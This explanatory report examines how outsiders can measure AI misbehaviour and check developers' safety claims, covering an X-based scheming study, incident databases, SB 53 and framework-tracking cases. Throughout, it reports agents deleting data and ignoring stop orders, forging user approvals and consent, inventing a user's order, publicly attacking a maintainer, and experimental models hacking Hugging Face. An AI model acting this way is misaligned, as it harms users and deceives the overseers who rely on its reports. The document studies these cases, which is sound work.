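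The public pages didn't show whether the agent had decided to write the post. A person could have written it and published it under the agent's name, or told the agent to attack Shambaugh. The agent could also have written it without a specific order. Activity at all hours would suggest that software was running the account, but it wouldn't rule out a person stepping in for one post.

The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and released the file of standing instructions that set its personality. The instructions encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down, but they didn't tell it to attack anyone. The owner also denied ordering the post or reading it before publication.

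This account is plausible and fits the tone of the post. But the owner had an obvious interest in blaming the agent, and releasing a file even days after the event doesn't prove that the agent was using that version at the time. The file also wouldn't show a separate message telling the agent what to write. A complete session log from the model provider, or a copy of the instructions independently dated before the post, would be much better evidence.

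## Can public posts show how often AI systems misbehave?

It took several people weeks to establish what one agent did on PyPI. Measuring how often AI systems misbehave would require many such cases, plus a figure for how much people use the systems. Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, instead collect complaints that users post on X and have AI models sort them. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, with the monthly number rising almost fivefold. The researchers have continued the count since then through their project, the Loss of Control Observatory, which has funding from the UK AI Security Institute.

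The posts are good evidence that some kinds of misbehaviour happen outside laboratories, but much weaker evidence of how common that misbehaviour is or whether it is becoming more common.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm (such as "deceive", "bypass" or "yikes"), and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, discarded clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the remaining posts and their images and scored each from 0 to 9. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event.

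| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts kept by the first model | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts scoring at least 5 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Incidents after merging duplicates | 698 | 78% |

The paper's abstract calls the 183,420 posts "transcripts", which is an overstatement. Any image could qualify a post for the search, and the second model rejected about 204 of every 205 posts. The paper compares only the second model's scores with human judgements, so it's unclear how many real incidents the first model rejected.

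Merging posts about the same incident made a big difference. One widely shared story accounted for 112 of the 895 posts, or one in eight. In that story, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal AI agents, deleted a user's emails and ignored her orders to stop.

The software grouped posts with similar wording, then posts that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. A final review covered groups of three or more posts. The paper calls this review "manual" but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it. The review split five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents. By the paper's description, however, two of the posts concern the same deleted database, two concern the same wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several agents' mistakes. The database deletion appears to be the one *Fortune* reported in July 2025,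 before the study period began. Three surplus incidents make little difference to a total of 698, but nobody reviewed the smaller groups.

### What a score of 5 means

Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as covertly pursuing goals that differ from what the user or developer intends. Their 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a much broader category that can include an agent that openly ignores an order not to publish code.

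| Score | What the post has to show | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, with an ordinary error less plausible than misbehaviour, but the evidence is partial, the act is minor or there are doubts about credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of something limited, such as one unexpected action | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, checkable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
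| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

Almost three quarters of the incidents have the minimum score. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a threshold of 7 only 30. (The one that scored 8 is the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer in a blog post.)

The scale also combines the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the behaviour in one score. A minor incident with strong evidence can get the same 5 as a serious one with weak evidence, so the table doesn't show how many of the 516 are doubtful and how many are minor. Separate scores for evidence and seriousness would have been more useful.

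Some of the most harmful cases may not involve misaligned goals. A user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the user's D: drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that misunderstood instructions could explain this and similar losses. Another case looks more like deception. Claude wrote a message approving its own deployment of a website and later said the user had written it, but it could have confused its own text with the user's.

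### How well did the model agree with people?

To test the scoring, two expert reviewers scored 52 posts using the same rubric. The researchers then compared the scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement on a scale while allowing for agreement by chance. It squares each difference between two scores, so a disagreement of four points counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one. The formula is:

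weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference / average squared difference expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Here is an invented example with four posts:

| Post | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The average squared difference is 0.5. Pairing each of A's four scores with each of B's gives 16 pairs, and their average squared difference, 14, is the level expected by chance. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.5/14, or 0.96. That is close to perfect, yet reviewer B found two incidents scoring at least 5 and reviewer A found only one. Kappa can be high because reviewers agree about the obvious cases, even if they disagree about which cases reach the threshold for being counted.

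The study's two reviewers had a kappa of 0.70, which counts as "substantial" agreement under a common guideline. The researchers combined the reviewers' scores into a consensus, usually by averaging them, and ran nine models on the posts three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the consensus, with a kappa of 0.77.

This doesn't show that the model is a better judge than a person. An average of two people's scores is less erratic than one person's, so it should be easier to agree with. The researchers also picked the best of nine models using the same 52 posts, which tends to overstate how well the chosen model performs.

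A bigger problem is that the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas in the main study fewer than one in 200 of the posts the model scored reached the threshold. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one irrelevant post in 400, it would produce about 460 false reports, more than half of the 895. A test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low. Having people rescore a random 100 of the 698 incidents would be a far better test and would take perhaps a few days.

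### Why did the count rise?

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Their statistical tests make chance a very unlikely explanation. The difficulty is that the number of incidents found depends on four things:

incidents found = amount of use × rate of misbehaviour × share that users notice and post × share that the search catches

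If people used agents 2.5 times as much and became twice as likely to post a clear screenshot when something went wrong, the number of such posts would rise fivefold even if the agents' behaviour didn't change.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the rise in incidents with two baselines. The number of posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to 53,449, and the number combining AI with a negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3. If incidents had kept pace with the screened posts, there would have been about 111 in the last month instead of 319. A general increase in complaints about AI therefore doesn't explain the rise. But because both baselines measure how much people talk about AI, they don't account for changes in how much people use agents.

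Use of agents probably grew a lot during the study period, when OpenClaw and several models designed for agentic work came out. A chatbot that misunderstands a request usually gives a bad answer, but an agent with access to files can delete them. Someone who switches from a chatbot to an agent creates many more chances for an incident without necessarily posting more often. An expert quoted by Common Dreams also expected marketing to lead more people to use these systems for riskier tasks.

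Posting habits could have changed in ways that the baselines miss. If users learned to include the agent's commands in their screenshots, the same behaviour might score 5 instead of 3. That would raise the share of screened posts that qualified, which did rise from 0.2% to 0.6%. Viral stories may have encouraged this change. Merging removes repeated posts about the same event, but not new posts from people who read the story and then noticed something similar. Both the email deletion and the matplotlib dispute went viral in February, the study's final month.

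Faked screenshots would explain the rise only if they had become a larger share of the total. That's possible, since people have more reason to fake screenshots about a popular topic, but there is no direct evidence of it. The researchers say that greater use of agents or changes in reporting could account for the trend.

### What a denominator would change

A rate needs a denominator, in this case the number of occasions on which an agent could have misbehaved. Suppose, purely for illustration, that users ran 10 million agent sessions in the first month. The same 319 incidents could then mean very different things:

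| Sessions in the last month | Incidents per million, first month | Incidents per million, last month | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 6.5 | 16.0 | About 2.5 times higher |
| 49 million | 6.5 | 6.5 | None |
| 100 million | 6.5 | 3.2 | Halved |

The trend can also depend on the denominator. If sessions became longer, misbehaviour could rise per session while falling per command. Developers have the records to calculate both rates separately for each model, but outsiders mostly don't.

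Even with good usage figures, posts on X would miss most incidents. Many people don't use X, employees may be unable to share their company's transcripts, and users can't post about deception they don't notice. If agents became better at hiding their actions, the number of reported incidents could fall even as the problem got worse.

Developers' internal records seem to contain far more cases. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. These may include tests and false alarms, so dividing that number by the Observatory's count wouldn't give a meaningful estimate of under-reporting.

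### Safeguards against false reports

Shaffer Shane and colleagues identify four ways a post could mislead them, and try to guard against each:

- For fake transcripts, the scoring model rejects jokes, scams and promotional posts and considers whether the evidence is plausible.
- It gives low scores to claims that seem exaggerated or lack context.
- If it can't tell scheming from an ordinary error, it must assume an error.
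- It flags behaviour from experiments so that the researchers can leave it out.

All four are instructions to the same model, which is generally given only the post. It can reject a clumsy fake but has no access to the user's account or the agent's logs. The researchers looked into the background of some incidents and suggest contacting the poster if more certainty is needed. They also prefer share links to screenshots.

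They compare their data to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients can report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator. Individual reports may be wrong, but a cluster of similar ones can still reveal a problem worth investigating. The comparison is a good reason to collect the posts but gives little support for using them to measure a trend, because Yellow Card reports can also increase when a drug gets bad publicity or more people take it. Medicines regulators can at least compare the reports with prescription numbers.

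### The count in July 2026

The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Observatory's August update. In the 30 days to 7 August, the Observatory recorded 338 incidents, or 11.3 a day, above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

The number of incidents nearly doubled from June to July, as English-language coverage emphasised, but June was unusually low. July's 306 incidents come to 9.9 a day, almost the same as the 10.0 a day in the last month of the original study. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had estimated growth of about 47% a month within their study period. At that rate, there would have been about 60 incidents a day by mid-July. They didn't predict that this growth would continue, but the later figures are a good reason not to extrapolate from the first five months.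 A rate that halves and then doubles could easily reflect product releases, news coverage or changes to the Observatory's own search.

The period covered by the Observatory's total is less clear. IT之家 reports in the text of its article that the Observatory had identified 1,664 incidents by 9 August, but the headline and several other outlets assign them all to 2026. If the total runs from the start of the original study, at least 65 of the incidents date from 2025.

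In the new cases, some agents inserted fake user messages to simulate consent, and one imitated its user's writing style to invent an order to delete source code. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent in Australia that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so its user could have the place. Most of the 2026 posts came from software developers. The Observatory says that a growing share of incidents are severe, though most caused no significant harm.

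InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports figures on uncontrolled AI behaviour, along with their source's warning that the figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems publicly.

### Databases built from the news

Older incident databases rely mostly on journalists. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its entries link to coverage of the event. In September 2026 its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed incident 1697, about a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. The incident number is close to the Observatory's 1,664 only by coincidence. The Observatory wouldn't count this incident, because the officer misused a tool that did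 what he asked.

The database itself uses the word "reportedly", which is sensible because the entry relies on the linked coverage. Readers can follow the link and judge the evidence themselves.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a larger and more automated monitor. Software takes articles from a news service, groups those about the same event, and labels each event as an incident or a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to harm). An AI model writes a summary of the event and a reason for the label. By mid-September 2026 the OECD had listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards. It states on the site that the information doesn't represent its official views.

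Some of the OECD monitor's labels are odd. It classified fraudulent advertisements on social media as an AI incident because the platforms' AI filters had failed to stop them. It also lists *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), a news story about the Observatory's July figures, as a single incident, although the story covers more than 300. Counting entries to measure how often AI causes harm would therefore partly measure how often journalists write about it.

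The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share accounts for growth in AI coverage, but not for growth in AI use.

News-based databases are better for deaths, lawsuits and other events that reporters investigate than for incidents like a deleted folder or a forged approval, which rarely make the news. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of the incidents they identified, and that reports can take weeks or months to appear in such databases.

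### Legal duties to report

The Observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026). Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and it allows the European Commission to fine them from 2 August 2026. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. This duty was due to start on the same date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so it may not cover many of them yet.

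Shaffer Shane and colleagues give the Act's reporting deadlines as 2 to 15 days and argue that an emergency response might need the information within hours or minutes. The definition of "serious" is a bigger limitation for measuring frequency. It covers harms such as death, serious damage to property and major disruption of critical infrastructure, so most of the 698 incidents probably wouldn't qualify. Reports under the Act, like those California's SB 53 requires from large developers, also go to the authorities instead of the public. A regulator could learn about incidents that no user noticed or posted, but it would still need the developers' usage figures to calculate a rate.

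## What can outsiders establish about a developer's safety claims?

Outsiders can check some kinds of claims about a developer's safety work more fully than others. Users sometimes catch an AI agent misbehaving, but they don't see how its developer tested it.

A publication claim is a claim that a developer published a document by a certain date. The document might be a safety framework, which explains how the developer will assess and limit severe risks, or a safety report on a new model (often called a system card or model card). Anyone with a dated copy can usually settle such a claim. For example, Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI published a full framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline.

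A behaviour claim is about what the released model does, such as refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent. Outsiders can settle part of the claim by buying access to the model and asking it, but they can't try every way of asking.

A process claim is about what happened inside the company. A developer might claim that its staff ran certain tests, that it protects its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run the model), or that a safety team received a share of the computing power. Outsiders can confirm or refute very little of this from public evidence.

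### "We tested the model for dangerous capabilities before release"

A developer that writes this sentence in a safety report is making several claims, and outsiders can check some of them.

| Part of the sentence | What outsiders can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested" | Which tests and results the developer published | Whether staff ran the tests as described, and whether they left out bad results |
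| "the model" | The name of the model in the report | Whether customers get the same version that staff tested |
| "for dangerous capabilities" | Which capabilities the report covers, and whether the framework lists others | How hard the testers tried to bring those capabilities out |
| "before release" | The dates of the report and the release | How long before release the tests ended, and whether a bad result could still have caused a delay |

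A developer's claim to have tested a model for safety could be true even if the testing was very weak. For example, the developer might have given an early version of the model a short chemistry quiz the night before release.

A long report with methods and results is better evidence than a one-sentence claim, because many employees would have to help invent it and any of them could expose the fraud. A company can much more easily leave something out than invent a whole report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely includes exact test conditions or shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

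Outsiders can repeat some of the tests after release. If the model does far better than the developer reported, the developer may have tested a weaker version or put too little effort into the testing. If the scores match and the report came out on release day, someone had very probably run the test by then. The match still doesn't show that anyone considered the result when deciding to release the model.

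### Tracking the documents

To check whether a developer kept a promise, an investigator needs the exact wording that applied on the day of the release. Document trackers save a dated copy of each framework and safety report, preferably in a public web archive as well, and check regularly for new versions. They use software to mark every change from the previous copy. Somebody has to read the changes, because replacing "will" with "may" can matter more than rewriting a page. A promise that has disappeared from one document may have moved to another.

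Bracketing narrows the date of a change in a document to the period between two saved copies, which is a week if a tracker saves one every Monday. If the developer released a model on the Wednesday of that week, the tracker needs another copy or a reliable date in the document to tell which version applied.

AI Lab Watch, a website that kept an early list of AI companies' commitments, argued that companies should show that they follow the good practices they announce. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, now tracks changes to safety policies and apparent violations of them on a dashboard called Watchtower. Gallagher describes several of its cases.

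In its August 2025 framework, xAI ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI justified the release by saying the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Readers can check whether the framework contained such an exception. Gallagher argues that dishonesty is, if anything, more dangerous in a model that acts as an agent.

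xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but since it was "just below the threshold" it must be the rate of lying.) A result that close to the limit should not reassure anyone much. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could easily move a score near 50% by three percentage points in either direction.

The case against Google depends more on inference. Google promises in its framework to re-evaluate a model after an update that brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing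 evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. That is plausible, but the dates don't prove it, and some of the jump in the score could come from the extra reasoning time. The public record shows that Google pointed to an older model's evaluation when asked about the update, but not which model was running or what the additional evaluations found.

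Document tracking gives its clearest results when a company changes its rules openly. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its core commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Anyone can verify this by comparing the two versions. The company replaced the promise instead of breaking it, so the change isn't a violation. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Outsiders couldn't have learned about that pressure from the texts, and they can't check whether he is right about its effects.

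### What California's SB 53 makes public

Since the start of 2026, some of these promises have been legally binding in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its requirements cover only those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies decide what their frameworks say about a list of required topics, and must then follow those frameworks.

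| What a large developer must produce | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Reviewed at least once a year | The public |
| A changed framework, with a justification | Within 30 days of a material change | The public |
| Summaries of a new model's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | By the time of release | The public |
| Summaries of assessments of risk from the company's own use of its models | Normally every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services |
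| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |

The 30-day period for publishing changes could mislead anyone tracking the documents. The wording seems to let a developer change its framework on 1 June, release a model under the new rules on 2 June, and publish the change at the end of the month. Until then, the release would look like a violation.

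Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A false claim to have tested a model before release could therefore break the law even if nobody was harmed.

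Only California's Attorney General can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation, so a watchdog that finds a breach has to persuade that office to act. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is more favourable. It describes a system in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check them, and says that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But it also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, which largely supports ARI's objection.

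### The allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project made its first allegation under SB 53 in February 2026, days after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was the first that OpenAI had classified as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project said this classification required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place.

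OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for extended periods, which it calls long-range autonomy, and that this model couldn't. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and disagreed that they were ambiguous.

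Outsiders can judge the wording. OpenAI published the clarification along with the model whose release depended on it, which counts against the company. Outsiders can't judge the model's autonomy nearly as well, because OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts, and said it had no definitive way to measure this ability. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks". That is a reason to ask whether the model can work autonomously, but it doesn't show that it can, since a programmer can supervise a long task.

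The second allegation is that OpenAI left risk tiers out of its safety reports. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose contents page lists risk tiers for four areas: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a tier from one to three in each area. It also reports that the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September gave no tiers. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53.

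OpenAI said it was confident it complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular regulations. It had published assessments of the new models under the Preparedness Framework. In its response, OpenAI explained how the two documents relate, but not what happened to the tiers.

Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing by reading the three reports, but only internal records could show whether OpenAI assigned them. If it assigned tiers but didn't disclose them, it may have failed to publish the required summaries. If it never assigned them, it didn't follow its own framework. The allegation is strongest on loss of control, because the Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it, and SB 53 includes a model evading its developer's control among the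 possible causes of a catastrophe.

### What California has enforced

After the February allegation, the Attorney General's office told *Fortune* that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53.

On 16 November 2026 the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over its models' July attack on Hugging Face. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law prohibits any unlawful business practice, so breaches of SB 53 could still become part of the case.

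*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the attack itself fell outside SB 53. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but not during a test designed to bring out that behaviour. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

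### Scoring companies on what they publish

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed eight voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, a commitment on research into societal risks became four questions, including whether the company advances AI safety research and whether it takes steps to protect children.

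For each company and indicator, the researchers searched the company's own documents up to the end of 2024. They gave a 1 if these showed that the company had met that part of the commitment, and a 0 if not. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analyses.

The average score was 54%. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple came last with four (13%). The average for securing model weights was only 17%. That commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Of the 48 points available to the sixteen companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned eight between them, and the other eleven companies earned none.

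The eleven scores of 0 mean that the search did not find sufficient public evidence, not that the companies left their weights unprotected. A company may have done nothing, or it may keep its precautions secret to avoid helping thieves. The relevant page may have been buried on its website or deleted. Some of the companies barely develop models, so they had less to protect. Apple signed only in July 2024, less than six months before the search ended.

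A disclosure score can also reward publicity. Suppose one company keeps its weights on isolated computers, watches for insider threats and limits access, but publishes nothing about it. A second company has weaker versions of all three protections but describes them in a convincing blog post. The second would earn three more points, raising its overall score by ten percentage points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies control their scores by deciding what to publish. California now alleges that OpenAI, the highest scorer, misled the public about its safety practices. A high disclosure score would not be a defence, though no court has ruled on the allegation and much of the alleged conduct came after the study.

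A zero is stronger evidence when the company promised to publish something. One of the eight commitments was to report publicly on models' capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations. If a thorough search finds no such report, the company probably didn't keep that promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show success, and suggest that companies report after six months what they have done to meet each commitment.

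### Testing a released model

Outsiders can test a developer's claims about a model's behaviour themselves rather than rely on documents. To check whether a model refuses to help with weapons, for example, a tester writes a set of requests, sends each one several times, and records the replies along with the date, settings and model version. Others should then be able to repeat the test.

Outsiders can disprove a claim that a model always refuses harmful requests by getting a single harmful answer, but no number of refusals can prove the claim. If a model refuses 300 out of 300 requests, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a model that failed that often would have about a 5% chance of refusing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰). At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 harmful answers. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble those of real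 users, but someone determined to get a harmful answer will keep rewording the request until something works.

The result applies to the product on the day of the test. A developer can change the model or the filters around it without renaming the product, and the tester may be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter. Testers who try to defeat safeguards also risk breaking the terms of service. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers who do this in good faith.

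Tests of released models also provide little evidence about the versions companies use internally. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with its models. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, so no customer could have tested them beforehand. Even if the public version of ChatGPT had refused every harmful request, those refusals would not have revealed the danger.

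### Audits with private access

Brundage and colleagues argue for frontier AI auditing, in which outside experts with deep, secure access to non-public information rigorously check a developer's safety and security claims. This access could include the inner workings of a model, training records, the allocation of computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. To check a developer's claim that it tested a model before release, auditors could compare the original test logs with the published results, check which version staff tested, and ask whether anyone objected to the release.

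The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 is the best that current audits achieve. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system.
- At AAL-2, they get more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole.
- At AAL-3, they take still less for granted, but such audits aren't yet feasible.
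- At AAL-4, which isn't feasible yet either, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. By their account, then, today's best audits could not rule out that a company had seriously deceived the auditor. An AAL-1 audit is still much better evidence of a process than a press release, especially if the auditor chooses which records to examine.

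The paper also acknowledges that companies usually arrange outside assessments through private contracts and can influence their timing, scope and publication. Auditors who depend on a company for income have a reason to be lenient. The paper proposes mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body to oversee auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. It also proposes that findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold, because changes to systems can make them misleading within days or weeks.

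Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably benefit from more auditing. But their argument about access doesn't depend on their motives. METR's review of Anthropic's hacking incidents shows that a developer can agree to share private records.

Gallagher's more serious objection is that an audit is only as useful as the standard it checks against. Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework to comply with SB 53, and she thinks it would probably pass an audit because it is easy to satisfy. She proposes that independent experts write the standards under government supervision, as in accounting.

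On the day California sued OpenAI, the company announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026). The value of this monitoring will depend on which records the evaluators can see and whether they can publish criticism without OpenAI's approval.

### What insiders and courts have revealed

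Insiders can sometimes settle a claim about a company's processes that no outsider could check. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, to be used over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen sources, that the team had never received close to that amount and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. A shortfall in the first year didn't necessarily break a four-year promise, but OpenAI had already disbanded the team by the time of the report.

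Anonymous insiders also described OpenAI's testing before the lawsuit. By early August 2026, four people familiar with its model training had told reporters that the company often ran several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. Four accounts are stronger evidence than one, but the sources may have heard the same thing from the same colleague. Internal monitoring records would be better evidence.

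According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to the Attorney General's investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the gap could come from different ways of grouping incidents, or from cases found after the public count. Outsiders couldn't have worked out the larger number from OpenAI's publications.

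Even a subpoena doesn't guarantee full access. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoena with mostly public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. A spokesperson points to the detailed technical and independent reports it has published since the Hugging Face hack, and says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint contains one side's allegations, so the subpoena answers themselves would be better evidence than the Attorney General's description of them.

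Private lawsuits can also make internal documents public. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organisations said that the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was producing new evidence of possible governance failures at the company (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The statement is part of a campaign against the deal that let OpenAI restructure as a for-profit business, so the trial's testimony and exhibits are better sources. Emails that employees sent each other before anyone expected a lawsuit can be especially good evidence of how a company made a decision, although each side presents the ones that help its case.

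SB 53 protects employees who report dangers or violations to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The employees' reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the Attorney General must give the legislature and governor an anonymised annual summary, which could show that employees are reporting problems without identifying the companies or the promises they broke.

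## How do careful investigations still reach wrong conclusions?

One phone call to an insider can sometimes settle a question that outsiders couldn't settle from satellite images, as happened in 2011 with a textile factory in Syria. Experts at the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, suspected that the factory had been designed to enrich uranium. The images were genuine and the experts knew their subject, but they read too much into a resemblance between two sets of buildings.

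### The cotton mill at Hasakah

IAEA investigators believed that A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani nuclear scientist who sold weapons technology abroad, had a government customer they hadn't yet found. A Kuwaiti newspaper claimed in 2006 that Syria had a secret nuclear programme in the city of Hasakah, so they looked at the largest industrial complex there. From 2009, they thought it resembled Khan's plans for an enrichment plant in Libya (Carnegie Endowment, 2011). One investigator said the layouts matched almost exactly, with a large building and three smaller workshops in the same arrangement (Lincoln Daily News, 2011). Even the car parks were similar, with covers to keep off the sun.

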